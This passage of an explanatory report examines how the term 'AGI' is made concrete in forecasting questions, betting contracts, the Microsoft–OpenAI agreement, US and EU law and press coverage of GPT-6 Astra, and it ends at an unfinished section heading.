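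The disagreement has probably also grown because the cloud itself has become larger, as newer definitions have joined those of the 2000s. If the two towns were three miles from the road instead of one, the directions to them from ten miles away would differ by about 33 degrees, three times as much as before, even though the driver was no closer. One reader who replied to Toner remembered AGI as having a fairly standard meaning a decade ago, and blamed people who change the definition so that they can claim to have met it. The older definitions were more varied than that reader remembers, but companies do now have much more to gain from the choice of definition.

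If people disagree mainly because some systems are close to the borderline, they should disagree mostly about systems that meet some definitions of AGI but not others, and start to agree again once a system meets nearly all of them. If people keep adding definitions, or changing them as machines improve, the disagreement could outlast any particular system. The evidence so far fits the first explanation better, because people who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI still agree that spam filters are not. A stronger test will be a system that does almost all paid work, remembers what it learns and masters new skills as fast as people do. If experts still disagree about whether that system is an AGI, closeness to the borderline will not be enough to explain why.

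"AGI" is still useful to people who only need a general direction. Toner does not object to "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful very soon, because nobody needs to know exactly what such a person expects. A student choosing between research on general systems and research on spam filters can also use the term without much risk. But it is too vague to be a good guide for someone who has to decide whether a particular system is AGI.

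## Turning AGI into forecasting questions

People can score a forecast only if they can agree on what happened, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to replace the vague term with something observable. The writer chooses a proxy for AGI and states the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding the answer. Forecasters give their probabilities, and someone eventually rules on the answer. In the meantime, other people quote the forecast, often without the criteria.

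The best-known examples are two questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts without betting money. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one.

### Choosing a proxy and writing the criteria

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests that a single system must pass. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened seven months later with four harder tests.

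| Question | Test | What the system must do | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Typed conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% | Yes |
| Weakly general | SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The score, yes; the limit on training, unproven |
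| Weakly general | *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls | Not shown as of February 2026 |
| General | Two-hour conversation | Pass as human with judges who are trying to expose it, using text, images and audio | No accepted result |
| General | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Average 90%, with at least 75% in every subject | The average, yes; every subject, uncertain |
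| General | APPS, a set of programming problems | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems on the first try | Probably |
| General | Model car | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hands or similar equipment | No accepted result |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," where the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American college admissions exam.

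Both questions require a unified system, so a developer can't meet the criteria by joining four specialist programs. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in a game.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker tests as met in February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, whereas a single model has to pass all four tests. A newer model probably could, but the separate results of three older models don't prove that.

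Some of the tests were also easier than their designers intended. Cohn, in work published by the OECD, explains that the Winograd challenge aimed to exclude systems that merely exploit statistics from large collections of text, but such systems did far better on it than anyone expected. A developer could even train one model specifically on schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, which would produce a unified system with very little generality. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance that the harder question is too weak as well at 76%, but only a handful of people had traded in that market (*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*).

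### How old tests keep a question open

Conversely, a system may have the ability and still not satisfy the criteria. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, last held in 2019, and no program ever won its silver prize. Somebody would now have to organize an equivalent contest and persuade Metaculus that it was hard enough. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that this is the hardest of the four weaker tests because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike an exam, it lets a judge keep changing the questions until the machine makes a mistake.

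A machine can also fail a Turing test by being too capable. To pass as human, it has to type slowly, make mistakes and hide knowledge that most people lack. Companies train their chatbots to say that they are AIs, so a commercial model may do badly on the test even if it converses well.

The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data made sense in 2020, because a model that had memorized hundreds of exams might do well without being able to do the mathematics. But companies now train models on much of the public internet and publish little about that data. A model that solves research problems in mathematics could pass the SAT, but its developer might be unable to show that it met the limit. To be sure, the developer would have to remove the exams and train another model, and no company has a commercial reason to do that.

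*Montezuma's Revenge* raises a similar difficulty. In 2018, researchers at Uber built a program that could get through the first level, but it needed vastly more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that it could learn this one, but someone still has to test it under the stated conditions.

Errors in a test can have the same effect. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample of the test's questions and found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 57% of those on virology. A model that knew the subject perfectly might therefore score below 75% on virology and fail the whole forecasting question.

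The criteria do allow a way around this. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder Metaculus question, can be settled in three ways. A system can pass all the tests in a direct demonstration, its developers can credibly state that it could pass them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. If a system would obviously pass the SAT, the committee could accept that without requiring a list of its training data. That would be sensible, but forecasters would then partly be predicting the committee's vote.

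Some questions leave the decision entirely to experts. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the same milestone but would count it as reached only if "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. A strict list of tests can become outdated. Experts can take new facts into account, but their employers may influence their judgment.

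### What the forecasts show

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027 for a weakly general system and November 8, 2030 for a general one. Half of the forecasters' combined probability falls before the median date. By early December, the median for a general system had moved about seven months earlier, to April 15, 2030. The reasons listed beside the forecast included a November blog post predicting that AI would start to improve itself very rapidly in 2027.

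The median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system was April 4, 2030 in early 2025, slipped to June 2033 by October of that year, and is now back to April 15, 2030. Forecasters have become somewhat more confident about the date, with the middle half of the probability narrowing from about eleven and a half years in early 2025 to about eight and a half in late October 2026.

The median forecast for the easier question was October 18, 2025 when the Manifold market on weak AGI opened. When that date arrived, the median was October 17, 2027. Over the next year, AI progressed rapidly, but the median moved only six weeks earlier, while the median for the harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier. The most likely explanation is that many forecasters think AI already has the ability, or nearly has it, and are predicting when somebody will run the tests and get the result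 accepted.

The range of forecasts supports this. In late October, forecasters as a group gave about a one in four chance that a qualifying weakly general system had appeared by September 23, 2026, a date already past, although some of them may not have updated their forecasts. The forecast can include past dates because Metaculus uses the date when a system's abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later.

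### Contracts that depend on an announcement

Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet real money on events, use none of these tests. Their AGI contracts pay out if a company announces that it has AGI, regardless of what its system can do. A contract pays a dollar if the answer is yes, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12%.

| Contract | What counts as a yes | Who or what confirms it |
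|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly states that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, official filings or any of about 20 news organizations |
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created an AGI | OpenAI, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" |

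The trading app Solflare, which offers Kalshi's contracts, lists the first contract as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, but the contract's rule concerns only whether OpenAI announces that it has. OpenAI could therefore settle the contract by claiming that a mediocre chatbot is AGI, while the answer would remain no if it built a machine that outperformed everyone at everything and didn't announce it.

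The second contract, in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, has stricter rules about wording. A company that calls its system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" does not qualify. This makes the contract easier to settle, but it also makes the outcome depend even more on the company's choice of words.

Another pair of Kalshi contracts shows how much a contract's price can depend on a model's name. On September 2, 2026, traders priced the release of OpenAI's next model, Astra, before October at 98 to 99 cents, but the release of a model called "GPT-6 or greater" in the same period at only 87 to 89 cents. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) explains the gap as a bet on what OpenAI would name the model. The company released it the next day as GPT-6 Astra.

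At that launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put the phrase in its headline. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) recounts that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Neither exchange is known to have ruled on these remarks. Under Kalshi's rules they should not count, because saying that an era has begun is not the same as stating that OpenAI has attained AGI.

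A statement by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a harder case. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that he told investors in late August that "we" had achieved AGI for many tasks. Kalshi's contract on any company covers Nvidia, and "achieved" is on its list of words. But "we" could mean the whole industry, and AGI "for many tasks" may not be AGI. The rule excludes vague adjectives but doesn't mention qualifications like this one.

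Polymarket's rule leaves more room for argument, since OpenAI could deny making a declaration that newspapers had reported. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the contract a C because it lists several sources without ranking them. Polymarket settles disputes through UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an answer that stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute escalates, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on it. Trading in this contract was modest, with 504 traders and a total volume of $78,000 by June 2026, according to Struct. The price was then about 12 or 13 cents.

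People had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She appeared, but Cohen (2026) reports that what she did was unclear enough to cause complaints on both exchanges. The two exchanges handled the matter differently, and one Kalshi trader took it to the US regulator. Exchanges that struggle to decide whether a famous person performed on live television will probably also struggle with a half-serious claim about AGI.

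Contracts that resolve when a company announces AGI are useful to anyone who cares about the announcement itself, such as an investor who expects it to move share prices. They are poor evidence about the technology, because companies also choose their words for legal and commercial reasons.

### How the criteria disappear

PredictStreet (2026) reported in February that Kalshi traders saw a 42% chance that OpenAI "will achieve AGI" before 2030. The traders had bet on whether OpenAI would say it had achieved AGI. Changing one verb would have corrected the article, but the contract's title also uses "achieve".

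Forecasts about AGI can seem to conflict when they are about different events. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before it. One person could believe both, since the first forecast is about a company's announcement and the second is about when the technology will arrive.

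Small details disappear too. The summary of Mollick's post describes the SAT requirement as "75% SAT performance", but the requirement is to outscore 75% of students, which in 2016 took a score of 600 out of 800.

### Using AGI as a starting date

Some questions are about what happens after AGI arrives, such as a Metaculus series of questions that begin "Five years after AGI". The median forecast for the share of Americans with a job at that point is 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year and put the chance of human extinction at 1%.

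Nobody can interpret these numbers without knowing which definition of AGI marks the start of the forecast period. If AGI means a system that does most paid work better than people, a fall in employment is almost part of the definition. If it means a system that can pass an exam and play an Atari game, employment might hardly change in five years. Two forecasters could agree about the whole future of the economy and still give very different answers because they define AGI differently.

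The answers to related questions can also be inconsistent. In late October 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after a weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for a weakly general system puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general system. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the one about a general system. But some of those 357 probably took "weak AGI" to mean something more impressive than a system that passes the four weaker tests.

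Questions of this kind are hard even with a good definition. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first, so nobody can score it if the condition never occurs.

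The definition of AGI matters less for some questions about it. Metaculus forecasters give an 87% chance that a group within a for-profit corporation will develop the first AGI. That forecast would be reasonable under nearly every definition in use, because companies build most of the leading systems.

### How wording changed the answers in surveys

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

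An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, or close to it. Yet the researchers' answers were 69 years apart. The two versions of the question did differ in other ways. Before answering about occupations, people had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These differences seem too small to justify a 69-year gap, and the most likely explanation is that many respondents did not have a settled view.

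The dates are now mainly of historical interest since the researchers answered before most of the progress of the last three years. The effect of wording still matters because it can mislead anyone who compares forecasts from different groups.

Suppose a panel of experts predicts when AI will outperform very good professionals at every desk job, and its median date is 2050. That is about 20 years later than the Metaculus median for a general system, but the two forecasts are about different events. The Metaculus standard requires a robot to build a model car, but its only test of professional work is interview-level programming.

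The panel's date would be earlier if its members had to assume that such AI will arrive this century. For example, a forecaster might think there is an 80% chance of it arriving by 2100. Under that assumption, the forecaster's median is the year by which the original probability reaches 40%, half of 80%. Without it, the median is the later year by which the probability reaches 50%.

### Why an average can be nobody's view

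Suppose 100 people forecast whether there will be an AGI by 2030. Half take AGI to mean a system that can do most office tasks, and give it an 80% chance. The other half take it to mean a system that can also do most physical work, and give it a 10% chance. The average is 45%, which nobody forecast under either meaning.

The two groups may not disagree. Anything that meets the second definition also meets the first, so a person can consistently give 80% to the first and 10% to the second. If the groups talked briefly, they might find that all 100 people accept both numbers.

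The average can also move without anyone changing their mind. If more people join and those thinking of office tasks grow to 70% of the group, the average rises to 59%. A newspaper might report that forecasters had become more optimistic about AGI. The median, which Metaculus uses, has the same problem. With 51 people at 80% and 50 at 10%, the median is 80%, but it falls to 10% if two of the 51 leave.

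The right answer would be 45% only if whoever settles the question is equally likely to choose either meaning, making the chance of a yes half of 80% plus half of 10%. A sensible trader would then pay 45 cents for the contract, but that price would reflect uncertainty about the ruling as well as about AI.

Written criteria are meant to keep forecasters from predicting different systems, but they work only if people read them, and nobody knows how many of the 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus have. A simple check would be to ask each forecaster which system they have in mind and, if the answers differ, to report each group's forecasts separately.

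### Splitting AGI into several milestones

Forecasters could replace the single question about AGI with several specific milestones and predict a date for each. One might be the first system to complete 80% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index to the standard of a paid professional. Another might be the first system that can use a skill without notes a month after learning it.

If Metaculus had asked about its four weaker tests separately, it could have settled the one on Winograd schemas years ago, and forecasters would have learned how good their predictions were. Everyone could also see that the question on the Atari game was still open and decide how much they cared. People who define AGI differently could use the same forecasts, each looking at the milestones that matter to them.

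But separate forecasts of several milestones do not give a forecast of AGI. Suppose three milestones each have a 70% chance of happening by 2030. The chance of all three is 70% if they always happen together, and about 34% if they are independent. It could be as low as 10% if no two ever failed together, because each has a 30% chance of failing, so at least one would fail 90% of the time. To estimate the chance of all three, forecasters would have to estimate how closely the milestones are connected, which is much of what people want to know when they ask about general intelligence.

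Splitting the question also divides forecasters' attention. About 1,900 people have forecast the first general AI system, while some questions about the world five years after AGI have fewer than 20 forecasters. The milestones can also become outdated, as the Winograd schemas did, and a list written today will omit any important ability that nobody has thought to test.

Metaculus could get a single date by asking when a system will meet every milestone on the list. That date would then depend on whichever test took longest, even if the only reason for the delay was that nobody had tried to get an AI to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

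## Contracts and laws that depend on whether AGI exists

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI existed. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. GeekWire puts that revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, so the payments came to roughly $4 billion a year. Under terms agreed in October 2025, they would have stopped once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built an AGI.

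AI systems mostly improve gradually, but a yes-or-no verdict on AGI changes a contract's terms all at once. The revenue share could instead have fallen steadily from 20% to zero as OpenAI's best system rose from 50 to 100 points on an agreed test. A disagreement over two points would then have moved the share by 0.8 percentage points, or $160 million a year, instead of putting the whole $4 billion in doubt. However, some rights can't shrink gradually. Somebody would still have to decide whether Microsoft has a license to a new model.

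### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The rule is easy to apply, but it forbids driving at 66 on an empty road and allows 65 in thick fog. The standard works better in both cases, but a driver can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott points out in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that a judge has to rule for one side even in a borderline case where the law gives no single right answer. He doesn't conclude that laws should always be precise, because a precise line can be arbitrary too. English law, for example, prohibits neglecting a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering, but sets no age at which parents may leave a child at home alone. Any fixed age would be wrong for some children.

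The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that standards guide people by making them think. For example, a driver who must slow down "appropriately" at a crossing has to look at the traffic. In an earlier article on torture, Waldron argued that people sometimes have no legitimate interest in knowing exactly where a line is. A husband has no legitimate interest in knowing how hard he may push his wife before it counts as domestic violence, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all.

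Vague terms work in law largely because of the institutions around them. Both sides usually accept that the judge is independent, earlier decisions make "reasonable care" much more predictable than the words alone, and a higher court or a legislature can correct a bad decision. Precedent is the support that AGI clauses lack most. Courts have decided a vast number of negligence cases, but a partnership that ends when AGI arrives will need only one ruling on whether it has arrived, and the judge will have no earlier rulings to follow.

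Businesses with a lot of money at stake often prefer clear rules. Insurers, Reuters reports, sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Early bonds were unclear about what they covered, and one reinsurer fought bondholders for five years over a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds use triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

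Whether a drug is safe and effective is very debatable, although Reuters calls contract triggers like drug approval "non-debatable". The companies in such a contract avoid the debate by relying on an agency they both trust, which has reviewed thousands of drugs. A contract could rely on an agency's decision about AGI in the same way if a comparable agency existed.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

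Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

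OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met that definition, and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, which was a reason to let it keep AGI out of investors' hands. But the standard was vague, and one side of the contract would judge whether it had been met. The Information reported that Microsoft executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

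Microsoft saw how independent OpenAI's board could be in November 2023, when the board fired Altman. GeekWire reported, based on court filings, that Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Altman soon returned, but the same board could have declared AGI with as little warning.

By then the companies had added a much more exact condition. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from OpenAI's unusual structure, which capped investors' returns. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

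The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the definition based on work, though some people took the report to mean that Microsoft and OpenAI had redefined intelligence as profit. If it was an addition, $100 billion in profit from advertising would not have been enough, and neither would a brilliant system that lost money. The threshold also protected Microsoft well. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and Microsoft's access to its technology ran only through 2030, so OpenAI was very unlikely to earn $100 billion in time. It could still have argued that its systems had the *ability* to earn that much, since the reported wording did not require OpenAI to have already earned it.

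OpenAI could still use the clause as a bargaining chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that people saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI needed its approval to turn the for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on that change. The clause therefore probably affected the negotiations even though OpenAI never invoked it.

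The two companies reached a new agreement on October 28, 2025. It still left OpenAI to declare AGI, but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that day with those OpenAI (2026) announced six months later.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
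| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel addressed the most obvious danger, that OpenAI would declare AGI to stop paying. It could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, but this was a minor weakness because OpenAI had little reason to delay. A bigger problem was that the announcement didn't identify the experts or specify who would choose them and how they would decide. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, wants people to check details like these before they accept a definition of AGI.

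It was also unclear which definition of AGI the experts would apply. The restructuring gave all shareholders ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so the earliest investors' profits were no longer capped. If the contract still defined AGI by that cap, the companies would have needed to fix the old figure in dollars or write a new definition. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but did not give the definition.

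Two months later, the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it had. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but none of the terms it lists depends on whether AGI exists.

A calendar date such as the end of 2030 is exact and needs no panel to verify it. Fixed dates also make it easier to value a company that may sell shares to the public. But OpenAI gave up the original purpose of the clause, which was to let a nonprofit withhold AGI from its commercial partner. It had already conceded most of this in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is also vague, and the companies may have to decide what it means.

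Altman told CNBC in early 2026 that OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when AGI arrives, because AGI was close. But a deal could still make payment depend on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or moving to sell shares on the stock market. When the deal became official, OpenAI said only that the money would follow when "certain conditions" were met, and GeekWire found the milestone blacked out in the public filing. If the report was right, the vagueness of "AGI" may never matter to this deal, because a stock market listing would also satisfy the condition and is easy to verify.

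### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead, if the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The promise is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety. The rival would typically need a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case.

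Whether anyone is that close depends on the definition. Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" system in 2027, which would be soon enough, but a "general" one not until 2030. These forecasts also cover all developers combined, while the promise applies to a particular rival. If five companies were equally likely to build the first AGI, and one was certain to do so within two years, each would have only a 20% chance of being first. If "success" only means building an AGI by then, even if another company does so first, several rivals could qualify at once, and the Charter doesn't specify which one OpenAI should help.

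OpenAI also decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and saying yes would mean giving up its own business. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. If that were literally true, no rival could get there first, and the promise would have lapsed without ever being used. Altman surely didn't intend a legal ruling, but his remark shows how easily the company could escape its commitment.

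A rival would probably struggle to enforce the promise in court, because OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles and the rival gave nothing in return. Some vagueness was sensible in 2018, when nobody could predict what the leading systems would look like. OpenAI could now make the promise more credible by letting someone outside the company decide when it applies and by choosing a trigger that person could observe, such as a rival's system doing most of the rival's AI research.

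Courts can sometimes decide a case about AGI without defining the term. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that the term came up throughout the trial but nobody discussed it directly. The judge reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case". Jurors could consider what OpenAI had promised its donors, and whether it had kept those promises, without deciding whether any of its systems was an AGI.

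### AGI in US defense law

Congress has passed a law about preparing for AGI, but very little in it depends on whether AGI exists. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarizes one section of the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section requires the secretary of defense to set up a committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet quarterly, study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. According to ETO, the committee's work includes policies for advanced AI systems, "including those approaching artificial general intelligence".

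AGORA's summary includes no test for AGI, and the committee can do its work without one. Officials have to attend its meetings whether they think AGI is a fantasy or has already arrived. The word "approaching" makes the description even vaguer, but this is useful in a law about planning, because a committee that had to wait for a confirmed AGI would start too late. At worst, a misunderstanding would probably lead the committee to study the wrong systems for a few months.

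Congress also chose a broader name for the committee. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) records an earlier proposal for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final name fits better because the committee also has to plan for powerful AI that nobody would call AGI. If Congress later wanted to ban AGI exports or put AGI under military control, it would need a much stricter definition.

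### General-purpose AI in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models". A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Although the name sounds like AGI, the definition includes no comparison with people, and many models that are far less capable than a person meet it.

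"Significant generality" is a vague standard, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the act, added a rough numerical guide in 2025. A model is likely to count if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text, and its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. The guide allows exceptions for models that exceed that number but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

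Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

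A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model for general intelligence before the model exists. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the threshold.

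The EU's AI Act can handle vagueness better than the Microsoft–OpenAI clause could. The Commission doesn't sell AI models, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. It will have to classify many models, so its decisions can form something like precedent. It can also change the threshold without new legislation. Mistakes do less harm too, because a misclassified model creates extra work for its developer or escapes some checks, but no company suddenly loses its rights to a technology.

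### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine Reason covered it in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

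It makes sense to include precursors because, if superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters fear, a court can't wait until someone builds it to decide whether it qualifies. Officials can look for a list of traits earlier, and they can check for each one without agreeing on what intelligence is. But if any one trait is enough, adding traits can only widen the ban. The list may then also catch ordinary systems, which is the danger Reason's title points to.

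Waldron's argument about torture gives some support to a vague ban, because a company arguably has no legitimate interest in knowing exactly how close it may come to building a superintelligence. The analogy is weaker for precursors to superintelligence. An ability that makes a system dangerous may also make it good at medical research, and developers have a legitimate interest in knowing how much of that ability they may build. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it prohibits.

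Precedent would be of limited help here. Courts could gradually clarify what counts as a precursor, since there would be many systems to consider, but they could rule only on systems that companies had already built. A licensing agency could decide before training starts and update the list as it learned more. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could in principle do this. To earn the trust that drug companies place in the Food and Drug Administration, the department would need technical experts whose jobs don't depend on AI companies, and such experts are hard to find.

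## What the public hears when people say "AGI"

Most people meet the term "AGI" in headlines and social media posts, where they have to guess what the speaker meant, whereas a contract can include its own definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia told the public that AGI was here without explaining what they meant.

### From the briefing to the headlines

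Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hedged for most of the press briefing on September 3. In the account Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman then closed with the unhedged line quoted in Fried's headline.

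Brockman had also discussed AGI in an interview recorded before the launch, which Thompson (2026) published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to a Chinese summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he predicted that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Reporters had to fit all this into a few words. The table includes versions from *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) and *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

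| Source | Wording | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, at the briefing | "not unreasonable to feel" that this is the AGI era | A feeling about a period |
| Brockman, in the interview, as quoted by AGI Society | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | One person's belief |
| Fried | Astra "may represent AGI" | A possibility about one model |
| Franzen | Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI | A probability, attributed to the company |
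| Constantin | Astra "qualifies as AGI" | A flat statement about one model |

The last version is partly accurate, since Brockman did say he thought AGI was here. But "qualifies" suggests that Astra met some standard, and he hadn't named one. An era can also begin gradually, without anyone having to say which system started it.

Reporters also defined AGI for their readers in different ways. Franzen used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* said that AGI usually means AI as intelligent as humans. A year earlier, a CNBC story carried by Newsio (2025) described it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

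Brockman's remark means something different under each of these definitions. Astra's score of about 21% on freelance projects is strong evidence against the claim in Franzen's article. If AGI has to perform *any* intellectual task, one clear failure refutes the claim. A reader who has only been told that AGI is "as intelligent as humans" can't easily check the claim.

### Huang's missing qualification

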